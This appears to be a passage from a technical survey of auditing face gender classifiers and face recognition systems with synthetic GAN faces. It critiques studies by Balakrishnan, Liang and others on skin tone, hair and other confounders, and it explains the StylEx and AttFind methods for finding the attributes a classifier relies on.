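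From then on, the auditors used the ratings, not the generator's settings, to define what each image showed. In one grid, the generator was set to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the auditors counted a man.

The auditors then dropped images that raters on average considered "likely fake" or worse. They also dropped faces with intermediate scores, from 0.4 to 0.6 for skin colour or gender and from 0.3 to 0.5 for hair length. This left 5,713 images. The auditors also removed children and teenagers because the parliament portraits show only adults, which left 5,335.

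A third of the images were gone by then, so at least a third of the grids had lost members. The analysis pools all the surviving images, so it does not depend on complete grids. It does not subtract the classifier's score for one face from the score for its counterpart, which Denton and colleagues did with smiles, so it produces no score sensitivity or flip rate. The grids are meant to weaken the correlations between attributes in the pool. This worked well for hair length, which varies with skin colour among people of the same gender much less in the synthetic set than in the photographs. Beards and makeup remained closely tied to gender. The study is therefore more like an unusually well-balanced observational audit than the word "matched" suggests.

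### Estimating the effect of one attribute

The auditors trained two gender classifiers, both 50-layer networks of the standard ResNet-50 design. One learned from CelebA, the celebrity photographs also used in the smile audit, and the other from FairFace, a collection meant to be more balanced by race, gender and age. On the auditors' own copy of the parliament portraits, both classifiers made most of their errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. If they show a different pattern on synthetic faces, the change of test images must therefore be responsible.

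For each synthetic image, the error e is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the raters' and 0 if it agrees. In a perfectly randomised set of images, one could estimate the average treatment effect (ATE) of dark skin on e by subtracting one error rate from the other:

$$\text{ATE} \approx E_{\text{dark}} - E_{\text{light}}$$

Because some correlations remained, the auditors adjusted for them with a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of an error from all the rated attributes together:

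$$\log \frac{P(e=1)}{1 - P(e=1)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{17} \beta_j x_j$$

Each x_j is 1 if the face has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't. The 17 traits are two levels each of gender, skin tone, hair length, beard and makeup, three facial expressions, and four adult age groups. A coefficient β_j is a change in the log odds of an error. A hypothetical coefficient of 0.7 would roughly double the odds, raising an error rate of 10% to 18%.

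Balakrishnan and colleagues name three conditions for reading a coefficient as a causal effect. The model must fit the way the attributes combine, include every relevant attribute, and leave out any attribute that is a consequence of the one under study, since such an attribute can "explain away" part of the effect.

None of the three conditions holds completely. The auditors found that error rates for combinations of skin colour and hair length could not be predicted by adding the separate effects, but the regression has no terms for combinations. The second condition fails because of earrings. The condition about consequences is a particular problem for gender, because moving a face towards "female" tends to add makeup and remove a beard. The regression includes both, so its gender coefficient omits any effect that comes through them.

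### What raised the error rate

Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects on the error rate, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. The raw error rates were consistent with this; among women with longer hair, for example, they did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men. The synthetic faces were at least as hard to classify as the portraits, and they produced errors on men as well as women, which made it possible to compare groups of men.

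Both models made the fewest errors on young to middle-aged adults. Before the auditors removed the children, the CelebA model often labelled small boys and babies as female.

The effect of gender depends partly on the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, most errors were on women, but a threshold of 0.8 minimised total errors. Some of the errors on women therefore probably reflect a badly placed threshold, which a developer can change without new training data.

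The auditors recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of every race to the training set, along with children, teenagers and perhaps older people. Later papers have repeated the main finding without its conditions. For example, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) summarises the experiments as revealing bias from gender, hair length, age and facial hair, "but not by skin color".

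### Beards and earrings

Two side effects of the generator complicate that headline, and Balakrishnan and colleagues reported both.

When the auditors lengthened a man's hair, the edit often gave him a beard too, probably because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have beards. Longer hair should push a gender classifier towards "female" and a beard towards "male", so the two effects can cancel out. The auditors think this is why hair length seemed not to matter for men. The raters had scored facial hair, so at least the regression could account for it.

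Earrings are a bigger problem because nobody had rated them. After collecting the ratings, the auditors noticed that turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which a classifier may well use as a sign of a woman. The paper presents this as an example of a hidden confounder, but it also bears on the main result, because dark-skinned women are the group with the high error rate on the portraits. If the edits added earrings to light-skinned women less often, a real penalty for dark skin would look smaller than it is, or disappear. Rating the earrings in 5,335 pictures and rerunning the regression would have cost a few hundred dollars at the study's rates.

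### When the raters use the same cues

This study counts a classifier's output as an error when it disagrees with the judgment of five strangers who looked at the picture. Buolamwini and Gebru also used the photograph to label gender, but they had the legislator's name and title too, such as "Mr" or "Ms". If strangers would take a woman legislator for a man, a classifier that outputs "male" is therefore scored as wrong on her portrait but right on a synthetic face that looks exactly like her.

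According to *Caring or daring?*, hairstyle is the strongest styling cue people use to sort faces by gender, and observers often mistake women for men when hair, jewellery and clothing are hidden. Apparent race also influences the judgment. In *Race is Gendered*, Johnson, Freeman and Pauker (2011) showed 77 students 110 computer-generated faces that were midway between male and female. The faces varied in steps from Black through white to Asian and were cropped to show only the inner face. The odds that a student answered "female" were 2.4 times as high for the most Asian faces as for the most Black ones. The software altered facial shape along with colour, so the result does not isolate the effect of skin tone, but it does show that human ratings of gender are not a neutral standard for comparing racial groups.

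Short hair raised the error rate for women even though the raters probably relied on hair too. The classifiers must therefore have relied on it more than the raters did, so the hair result is, if anything, stronger than it looks. The skin-tone result is weaker, because a negligible effect on disagreement between classifiers and raters could mean either that neither responded to skin tone or that both did to a similar degree. Pruning makes it harder to tell which, because it removed the faces with gender ratings in the middle of the scale, where skin tone would be most likely to change a gender judgment.

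The auditors could have avoided the problem by also comparing the classifier's raw scores for light and dark versions of the same face, which requires no gender labels.

### Other experiments on skin tone

Two years earlier, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues had already changed skin tone experimentally in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They collected 1,204 parliament portraits, nearly the same set, and changed the brightness of the skin pixels directly, without a generator. They then recorded how the score from IBM's commercial classifier changed, where 0 means female and 1 means male. One version of the edit shifted the brightness by a constant, and the other, which looked more realistic, remapped the whole range of skin brightness to that of a different skin type.

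They concluded that skin type has a minimal effect. When they lightened the dark-skinned women by a constant, the 95% confidence interval for the average change in score was −0.013 to 0.015. With the more realistic method it was −0.071 to −0.003, which excludes zero and suggests a slight shift towards "female". Lightening corrected the label for five of the 212 women with the first method and nine with the second, which they call very few. But by their count IBM's system had misclassified only 33 of the women, so lightening corrected 15% or 27% of the errors, more than a minimal share, before subtracting any new errors it may have caused.

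Muthukumar and colleagues' evidence on hair fits poorly with the explanation that Balakrishnan and colleagues prefer. IBM's classifier correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired dark-skinned women. For light-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Accuracy was higher for women with long hair, but the gap between light and dark skin was still 15 percentage points among short-haired women and 7.5 among long-haired women. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on tightly cropped faces with no hair in view. One of these correctly classified 66.3% of the dark-skinned women and 80.6% of the light-skinned women, so a large gap can arise without any information about hair.

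(The two teams even disagree about how much short hair there is in the portraits. Balakrishnan and colleagues see almost none among the light-skinned women, while Muthukumar and colleagues put it at 46%. The higher figure doesn't fit its own paper. If IBM's system was wrong about 10% of those women, it must have been wrong about at least 4.6% of all light-skinned women, and the paper gives 1.5%. A share of about one in ten would fit.)

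Muthukumar and colleagues suspect facial structure and cosmetics instead. They trained a small network on CelebA and searched for the smallest portion of each portrait that was enough for the network to label it correctly. For women, this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips were often reddened. This agrees with the effect of makeup in the synthetic faces. However, the synthetic faces couldn't test facial structure, because no axis of the grid varied it. StyleGAN2 also tends to generate European-looking faces, so darkening their skin may produce dark-skinned women without facial features common among the women in the African parliaments.

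The closest thing to a repetition of the skin-tone test gave a different answer. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, took 30,000 celebrity photographs, found a latent code for each in a newer generator, StyleGAN3, and moved the codes towards lighter or darker skin. They ran the results through three commercial systems and a public model trained on FairFace. To avoid blaming the classifiers for imperfect reconstructions, they compared each edited picture with the generator's unedited copy and not with the original photograph. Converted from accuracies into error rates, their results are:

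| System | Women, lighter | Women, unedited | Women, darker | Men, lighter | Men, unedited | Men, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.16% | 0.33% | 1.16% | 9.34% | 5.18% | 2.27% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.09% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 7.41% | 4.20% | 2.28% |
| Clarifai | 3.96% | 4.69% | 6.96% | 19.86% | 14.06% | 7.80% |
| FairFace model | 0.23% | 0.51% | 1.79% | 12.44% | 7.09% | 3.43% |

Lighter skin made all four systems answer "female" more often and darker skin made them answer "male" more often, so skin tone had opposite effects on the errors for women and men. Darkening the faces, for example, raised the FairFace model's errors on women by 1.3 points and lowered its errors on men by 3.7. A regression with a single skin-tone effect for both genders, like the one on the synthetic grids, handles this pattern badly because the opposite effects partly cancel when averaged.

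Cancellation can't fully explain the result, since Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared women with women and men with men and found no consistent pattern. But their eight groups averaged only about 670 images each. If two such groups have error rates around 10%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, enough to hide changes as small as those Thong and colleagues found for women.

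The newer result is also open to doubt. Thong and colleagues kept the gender labels of the original photographs and had nobody rate the edited ones. If the lightening edit also added makeup or softened the face, human observers would have shifted towards "female" too. This is plausible, since *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that image generators put blush and contouring on women's faces, which alters their measured skin tone. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) found a related problem with programs that score how attractive a picture is. Their scores appeared to be strongly related to skin lightness on generated faces, but on real photographs the main measure changed sign and shrank to about a seventh of its size.

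The brightness edits to real portraits, which involved no generator, only slightly support Thong and colleagues' results. Lightening dark-skinned women with the more realistic method moved the scores towards "female", but the constant shift had no clear effect. When Muthukumar and colleagues darkened the light-skinned women, both confidence intervals included zero, and any shift was, if anything, towards "female", the opposite of what Thong and colleagues found. Taken together, the three experiments most likely mean that skin tone has a small effect of its own on some gender classifiers and little or none on others. For women, the largest change from darkening the skin was 2.3 points, with Clarifai, while the gaps between darker and lighter women in the parliament portraits were between 19 and 29 points. The systems and photographs differ, so the comparison is loose, but skin tone alone seems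 far too weak to account for those gaps.

### Whether two research models can stand in for the rest

Balakrishnan and colleagues left out commercial systems because vendors change their products without notice, and nobody could have repeated the test later. That is a fair reason, and the two research models are a sensible substitute because they made similar errors on the portraits. But models can fail on the same people for different reasons, and some models don't fail on them at all.

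*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three widely available gender classifiers on faces from two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion and found large differences in accuracy. InsightFace correctly classified 39.5% of the Black women from the older version and 58.5% of those from the newer one, while DeepFace correctly classified 32.5% and 58.5%. FairFace correctly classified at least 95.5% of the women in every racial group, so an auditor who tested only FairFace would have missed the problem. Commercial systems also vary. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), the disparities on one set of photographs ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. A negligible effect of skin tone in two ResNet-50 models is therefore weak evidence about any other product, and an auditor has to run the test again for each one.

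### A real disparity without a skin-tone effect

Even if the skin-tone result is right for some classifier, that classifier may still fail far more often on dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru measured how often three products misclassified the women in six parliaments, and the error rates they found are valid whether the cause is skin, hair, makeup or face shape. A mislabeled woman is also no better off if the system reacted to her hair rather than her skin.

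A buyer deciding whether to use a classifier in Senegal needs its error rate on people there, which has to be measured on photographs of them. The synthetic grids are more useful to a developer who wants to repair the classifier and needs to know which features cause its errors.

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, hair length affected the classifiers' errors on women but hardly affected those on men, so the average effect of hair length depends on the proportion of women among the faces tested. This counts against the paper's claim that its measurements are valid across populations because they are properties of the algorithm and not of the people in the test set. To predict the errors in a new population, an auditor would need the effect for each combination of attributes and the share of people with that combination.

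## Face recognition tested with pairs of synthetic faces

A face recognition system compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Phones and banks use it to check a face against one stored picture, which engineers call verification, and police use it to search a whole database. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken matches in the United States up to March 2026.

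In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended the synthetic-face method from gender classifiers to face recognition. Recognition is harder to test this way because the right answer depends on whether two pictures show the same person, and synthetic faces have no real person behind them. Two images made from neighbouring latent codes may look like one person or like two sisters, and the generator provides no way to tell which is correct.

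The identities in real photographs are known, but testing with them has the usual drawbacks of an observational audit, and some groups are underrepresented. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports that White faces make up 63% to 88% of the pairs in five standard test sets.

### False matches and false non-matches

The system converts each picture into a list of numbers, f, and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

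$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{f_A \cdot f_B}{\lVert f_A\rVert\,\lVert f_B\rVert}$$

It declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Here are invented scores for two groups, with a threshold of 0.60:

| Invented group | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | FNMR | FMR |
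|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.38, 0.30, 0.22 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.64, 0.50, 0.41, 0.35 | 25% | 25% |

Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes group B's false match but not its missed match, and lowering it to 0.52 does the reverse. No threshold removes both, because one pair of strangers scores higher than one pair of pictures of the same person. Auditors therefore plot FNMR against FMR over all thresholds. If group B's scores were group A's scores minus 0.1, the two curves would coincide, and giving group B its own threshold would equalize the two groups' error rates. The curves for the scores in the table differ, so the system is worse at telling group B's faces apart.

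### From 100 seeds to 48,000 pairs

Liang and colleagues used EG3D, a GAN that models the head in three dimensions and can therefore turn it to a chosen angle. They generated 100,000 faces and labelled their race and gender with FairFace, a public classifier. They then fitted four linear boundaries in the latent space, one for gender and three that each separate one racial group (Black, White or East Asian) from the rest. Starting from a random face, called a seed, they moved along the directions defined by these boundaries to produce six prototypes, a man and a woman in each racial group. These prototypes serve the same purpose as the transects in the gender study.

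From 1,000 seeds, a human annotator kept 300 whose prototypes looked real and showed the intended race and gender. To limit near-duplicates, an algorithm then picked 100 of these one at a time, always adding the seed whose face shape differed most from its closest match among those already chosen.

The auditors changed each of the 600 prototypes in four ways. They turned the head by 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and used a separate neural network to light it from above, below, left and right. They also made the face younger in two steps and older in two steps, and moved the expression in two steps towards a frown and in two towards a smile. With the original, that makes 17 pictures per prototype and 10,200 in all. They also painted everything except the head white.

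They formed 12,000 same-identity pairs by pairing each prototype with its own versions, and 36,000 different-identity pairs by pairing it with versions of three other prototypes of the same race and gender. That makes 20 same-identity pairs per prototype, but each prototype has only 16 altered versions. The other four pairs apparently match the unaltered picture with itself, once for each of the four attributes, and would make up a fifth of the same-identity pairs. Any recogniser should accept them, which would make the FNMR in every group lower than it is for altered pictures alone.

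### Nine annotators per pair

As in the gender study, the correct answers came from human judgments rather than the auditors' intentions. Nine online annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different", for a total of 432,000 judgments from 1,905 people.

Each pair received nine answers on a scale from 0 (likely same) to 1 (likely different). The auditors dropped the two highest and two lowest and averaged the other five to get what they call the Human Consensus Identity Confidence. A pair counts as the same person if this value is 0.3 or less, a cut-off just above "possibly same" (0.25). For example, if the nine answers are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, the plain average is 0.36, and the pair would count as two people. The trimmed average is 0.25, so the pair counts as one person, because trimming removes the two "likely different" answers.

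Trimming was a sensible precaution because the annotators disagreed considerably. The median standard deviation of the nine answers was about 0.3. Liang and colleagues call this good consistency, but choosing among the five answers at random would produce about 0.35. Averaging the nine answers reduces the noise to roughly 0.1 per pair, so many pairs near the cut-off could have fallen on either side. The differences between groups stayed much the same when the auditors moved the cut-off to 0.2 and to 0.4, which suggests that borderline pairs did not cause them.

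People also tend to recognise faces from their own demographic group better than faces from other groups, and the auditors could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. If most annotators found Black faces hard to tell apart, they would have labelled some pairs of different Black people as the same person. When a recogniser correctly separated those pairs, the audit would have counted each one as a false non-match. Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference between groups in how annotators rated the pairs, which is reasonable evidence against a large bias in the labels.

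### Errors by group and condition

The auditors excluded pairs containing a face that annotators considered very fake, which left 11,682 same-identity and 35,406 different-identity pairs. Most of the rejected faces had visible faults such as ring-shaped marks or badly cut-out hair, but some were men with hairstyles more typical of women, so the filter also removed plausible faces.

They tested three public research models, which differed in their training photographs. Two used the ArcFace training method, on the collections Glint360K and MS1MV3, and the third used SphereFace on VGGFace2. All three made the fewest errors on White men and women. The other groups' errors depended on the model and on what had changed between the two pictures:

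| Changed attribute | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | Clear racial differences in all three models; the Glint360K model did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Mostly small; the MS1MV3 model did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three did best on White men |
| Age | All three did worst on Black men; the VGGFace2 model did much better on White faces |

Liang and colleagues published these results as curves. Small gaps between the curves are weak evidence because each group's roughly 2,000 same-identity pairs come from only 100 prototypes, so a few odd faces can affect many pairs.

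Changes of pose and expression affected the models more than changes of age and lighting. This ranking depends on how far the auditors moved each attribute, and there is no common scale for comparing, say, a 30-degree turn with a change in age. The expression edits may also have changed other features of the images. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, which reused these faces under the name CausalFace, found a slight correlation between smiling and brightness and corrected for it.

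The models also gave higher similarity scores to two different people of the same race and gender than to two people from different groups. False matches therefore occur mostly within groups, and a test that pairs people at random makes a system look better than it is. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) also found, using faces from other generators, that accuracy was often notably lower on pairs from the same demographic group than on mixed pairs.

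### What the race edit changes

The attribute directions depend on FairFace's automatic labels, which Balakrishnan and colleagues had mostly avoided. FairFace is fairly accurate on generated faces, though perhaps less so than on photographs. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) measured its gender accuracy at 97.2% on CelebA and 94.5% on GAN images, and *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that it identified the intended race of 95% to 96% of faces from two diffusion models. Scattered errors at that rate would hardly shift a boundary fitted to 100,000 faces, but systematic errors could tilt it. The people selecting seeds would notice a prototype that looked like the wrong group, but not one that looked like the right group and had also acquired a particular haircut.

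Even with perfect labels, the race direction would combine several features, because a boundary between faces labelled Black and all others reflects everything that differs between them, including skin tone, hair, and the shape of the nose and lips. The study can therefore show that errors differ between the groups as the generator renders them, but not which feature causes the difference.

The generator might also produce less varied faces for one group. In a later audit, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) found that only about 5% of the faces they kept from another generator, StyleGAN3, appeared Black. A generator trained on few Black faces might turn 100 different seeds into Black faces that resemble each other too closely, which would cause some of the recogniser's false matches. The annotators should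 have noticed this resemblance too, and their ratings did not differ by group. But they disagreed so much on the five-point scale that their ratings would miss a subtle loss of variety, and recognisers can be sensitive to differences that people don't see.

Annotators may also have matched the hair instead of the face, because versions of one prototype often have nearly identical hairstyles. If an age edit changed the bone structure but kept the haircut, annotators might answer "same" where a recogniser that ignores hair would classify the faces as different people. Liang and colleagues removed the hair with segmentation software and obtained similar trends, so the models' use of hair is unlikely to explain the results. The annotators' use of hair still could, unless they also judged the hairless pictures.

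### Why the skin-tone result can still hold

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that skin tone had a negligible effect on gender classifiers, while this study found that race had clear effects on recognition. Both findings can be right, because the gender study edited skin colour, while the race edit also changes the face's shape. A recogniser relies on shape, so race could affect it even if skin tone alone did not.

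The tasks also differ. A gender classifier only has to separate two large classes, which it can do adequately without learning what distinguishes one Black woman from another. A recogniser has to learn those differences, and if its training photographs include few Black women, it may lack the features to tell them apart, even when it correctly classifies all of them as women.

Skin tone might still affect recognition by changing how bright a face looks in a photograph. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) scored pairs of real photographs of the same woman and measured the gap between the score distributions of Caucasian and African American women. They then selected pairs so that the brightness of the facial skin was similar in both groups. Matching the median brightness reduced the gap by up to 46.8%, and matching the whole distribution of brightness reduced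 it by up to 57.6%. Brightness depends on both skin and exposure, so this doesn't isolate the effect of either. A recognition audit that edited only skin tone would help, and Liang and colleagues' design could accommodate one.

### Later audits with synthetic faces

Cuellar and colleagues tested the kind of search that police carry out. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3 and drew a gallery of 167 whose racial mix resembled that of the United States. They then searched it with 167 other images, 83 of which were degraded copies of faces in the gallery, and repeated the procedure 256 times with new samples. The degradations were motion blur, lower resolution, and changes of contrast, brightness and pose. Because each true match was a copy of a gallery picture, the auditors knew the right answer without asking annotators. This also made the task easier than a real investigation, in which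 the two pictures come from different days and cameras.

Blur and low resolution caused the most missed matches. False matches were most common when the picture was close to its original quality, which is also when an investigator has least reason to doubt the result. Even then, the rate of false matches was far below the highest rate of missed matches. Black women had the worst results overall, while White men often had the lowest rate of false matches. The gallery's makeup should, if anything, have helped Black women, because it held many more White faces that a White man could be confused with.

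*Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 27,780 images showing 926 synthetic identities in eight racial groups. The ArcFace model's accuracy was 92.7% on pairs of White faces, 86.4% on Black faces and 77.7% on East Asian faces. For FaceNet, an older model, the figures were 89.5%, 79.0% and 63.0%. The pairs were difficult because the researchers kept the least similar pictures of each identity and the most similar pictures of different people. The groups consist of unrelated faces, not edited versions of the same seeds.

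A more basic problem is circularity. Baltsou and colleagues made the extra pictures of each identity with two tools that rely on a recognition model to keep the face the same, and one of the tools uses ArcFace itself. If that recognition model gives two East Asian people similar codes, the tool will tend to make them look alike, and the recogniser being tested will confuse them. The test would then partly measure the weakness of the model used to make the pictures. Korshunov (2025) raises the same objection to synthetic face sets in general, since many generators depend on recognition models trained on real faces and inherit their biases.

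In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to that of Liang and colleagues. They made 10,000 images of 1,000 identities in five groups with StyleGAN3 and used a diffusion model to change only lighting, pose or expression. They attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. That conflicts with the earlier study, in which the groups differed least in the lighting condition. Pangelinan and colleagues' photographs make a large role for lighting plausible, but the numbers in *GANDiff-FR* are hard to rely on because the paper gives the largest gap between groups as 6.3 percentage points for ArcFace and 2.5 for the newer AdaFace, while its table of results by group implies 4.4 and 1.3.

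Other auditors assume the identities of the faces. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) treats every generated headshot as a different person and counts any match as false. This needs no annotators, but if the generator produces the same face twice, a correct match is counted as the recogniser's error. In these designs, only human judgments guard against this mistake, though they are noisy.

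### Whether synthetic and real test sets agree

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic and 7 real test sets to see whether the models ranked in the same order on both kinds. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Two synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real sets, about as high as the real sets had with each other.

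ControlFace10k did worst, at −0.52, so better models tended to rank lower on it. In *SIG*, Nzalasse, Raj and colleagues (2024) built it specifically for auditing, with 3,336 identities balanced by race, gender and age, but its different identities look too similar to each other. Balancing the groups evidently doesn't make a test set valid, so an auditor should check that a synthetic set separates good models from bad ones before using it to compare groups.

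The opposite inference isn't safe either, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not break down their results by demographic group, and a set could rank models correctly while exaggerating or hiding the differences between groups. The evidence on this point is indirect. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) tested three versions of a recogniser on real photographs from four groups. In every condition, the false match rate was highest for African faces and lowest for Caucasian ones, which fits the racial pattern in Liang and colleagues' synthetic pairs.

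Real photographs do not provide a fixed standard for gender differences in accuracy. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) used two test sets of real photographs. One balanced the number of people and images in each group, and the other also balanced head pose, image quality and brightness. Among Asian and White faces, the sex with the higher accuracy in one set had the lower accuracy in the other. Liang and colleagues also found inconsistent gender differences, so there may be no general gender gap, only gaps that depend on the model and the images.

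Recognition systems have also improved a great deal since the three research models. According to the Science News article *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?*, error rates in US government tests have fallen by more than 90% since 2018, and one researcher argues that groups hardly differ once accuracy reaches 99.9%. The difference is then small in percentage points, but a search applies the false match rate to every face in the database. At a rate of one in a million, a search of ten million faces returns about ten wrong people, and for a group with three times that rate, it returns about thirty.

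## StylEx: training a generator to reveal what a classifier uses

The smile, gender and face-recognition studies edited attributes that the auditors had named in advance. An engineer working with retinal scans may not know which marks to test, and may have no labelled examples of them.

StylEx, which Oran Lang and colleagues at Google presented in *Explaining in Style*, searches a generator's StyleSpace coordinates for candidate attributes. The auditor first trains that generator specifically for the classifier under audit.

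Earlier tools only partly explained a classifier's decisions. Heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM mark the regions of an image that influenced a decision, but a highlighted eye could matter for its size, colour or shape. GANalyze, which uses a generator as StylEx does, gradually turns an image from one class into another, but it changes all the relevant attributes at once. When it turns a lion into a cheetah, nobody can tell which of the changes affected the classifier's decision.

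### What an ordinary generator leaves out

The search can find an attribute only if the generator draws it. One of the classifiers that Lang and colleagues examined detects diabetic macular edema (DME), a swelling at the centre of the retina. A well-known sign of DME is hard exudates, small yellowish deposits. If these covered, say, one pixel in 500, a generator that omitted them but copied the rest of the scan perfectly would get only 0.2% of the picture wrong, so training that rewards overall resemblance does little to make it draw them. When the researchers trained a generator on retinal scans without involving the classifier, its pictures all came out as "healthy".

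### Putting the classifier into the training

StylEx trains three networks together: an encoder, a generator of the StyleGAN2 type and a discriminator. The classifier stays fixed. The encoder E estimates a latent code for a photograph x, and StylEx appends the classifier's output f(x) to that code. Each layer of the generator converts this longer list into style numbers s by taking weighted sums and adding an offset, and the generator draws a reconstruction x′ from them:

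$$s = A\,[E(x),\, f(x)] + b, \qquad x' = G(s)$$

Every style coordinate can therefore depend directly on the classifier's output. Lang and colleagues added this input so that StyleSpace would contain more attributes that affect the decision. The encoder lets an auditor start from a real photograph, which most earlier audits did not do.

The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

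The adversarial term is the usual contest with the discriminator, which keeps the pictures realistic. Path regularisation comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal length in the latent space to change the picture by similar amounts. The reconstruction term adds up three distances between the photograph and its copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1$$

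The first term compares the two pictures' pixels. The second, LPIPS, compares another trained network's responses to them, which matches human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The third compares their latent codes.

The classifier term is new. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the classifier's output on the reconstruction and its output on the original:

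$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[f(x')\,\Vert\, f(x)\big] = \sum_y f_y(x') \log \frac{f_y(x')}{f_y(x)}$$

For example, suppose the classifier gives a scan a 90% probability of disease. If the reconstruction loses the exudates and the probability falls to 20%, the divergence is 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. If the reconstruction keeps them and the probability is 85%, the divergence is about 0.01. Losing a detail that hardly affects the pixel distance can therefore greatly increase the total loss.

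Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, learned from the StylEx team that this training took about a week on eight graphics processors. The auditor has to repeat the training for every new classifier.

### How AttFind chooses coordinates

AttFind is the name of the search. It works with logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class model, a rise of 1 in one logit multiplies the odds of that class by about 2.7. Probabilities would hide some effects, since a score of 0.999 has almost no room to rise. For a target class y, the procedure is:

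1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to y.
2. For each image, shift each style coordinate up and then down by a fixed amount, redraw the picture, and record the change in the logit for y.
3. Average the changes over the images, and discard any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
4. Put the coordinate and direction with the largest average on the list.
5. Remove every image that this one edit moved by more than a threshold t, and return to step 3 with the rest. Stop when no images remain or the list has M entries.

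This invented example uses three pictures of cats, "dog" as the target class and a threshold of 1. Each entry gives the rise in the dog logit from moving the coordinate in its better direction. Moving it in the opposite direction lowers the logit.

| Invented image | Mouth opens | Ears fold | Pupils widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

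AttFind first selects the mouth, which has the highest average. That edit moved images 1 and 2 by more than 1, so both drop out. On image 3, the ears score 1.5 and the pupils 0.1, so AttFind selects the ears next, even though the pupils had the higher average over all three images. Image 3 then drops out too, and the search ends.

AttFind never adds pupil size to its list, although widening the pupils changed the classifier's output by more than the threshold on two of the images. The list is a short set of edits that together affect most images, which makes it useful for an explanation. An auditor should not treat it as complete, because it may omit an attribute that the classifier responds to strongly. Before concluding that the classifier doesn't rely on an attribute, the auditor has to look up that attribute's average effect.

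(Two details matter to anyone rewriting the code. The published pseudocode continues while the list is short *or* images remain, so it can end up averaging over no images at all; the accompanying text gives the correct rule. It also appears to subtract the score of the original photograph instead of the unedited reconstruction. Any error in the reconstruction then counts as part of the edit's effect, though the classifier term in the training loss keeps that error small.)

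AttFind's search is slow because StyleSpace is large. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) adapted StylEx to 256×256-pixel chest X-rays, using a generator with 3,040 searchable coordinates. To shift each coordinate in both directions for 600 images, AttFind must generate about 3.6 million pictures, which took 12 hours. Their replacement, EigenFind, uses principal component analysis to extract eight directions from StyleSpace and tries only those. It took five minutes and found a label-flipping edit for 91% to 95% of images, compared with 94% to 96% for AttFind. But each EigenFind direction mixes many coordinates, so an edit may change several features at once. AttFind edits single coordinates to avoid this.

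### Explaining a single image

The same coordinates can also explain a single decision. The auditor applies each listed edit separately to the image and keeps those with the largest effects, a method Lang and colleagues call independent selection. An attribute can be decisive for one person but unimportant on average. In van de Geijn and colleagues' rerun with a classifier of perceived age, the top five attributes for one face were glasses, white hair, a covered neck, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Over 250 faces, the top four were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour.

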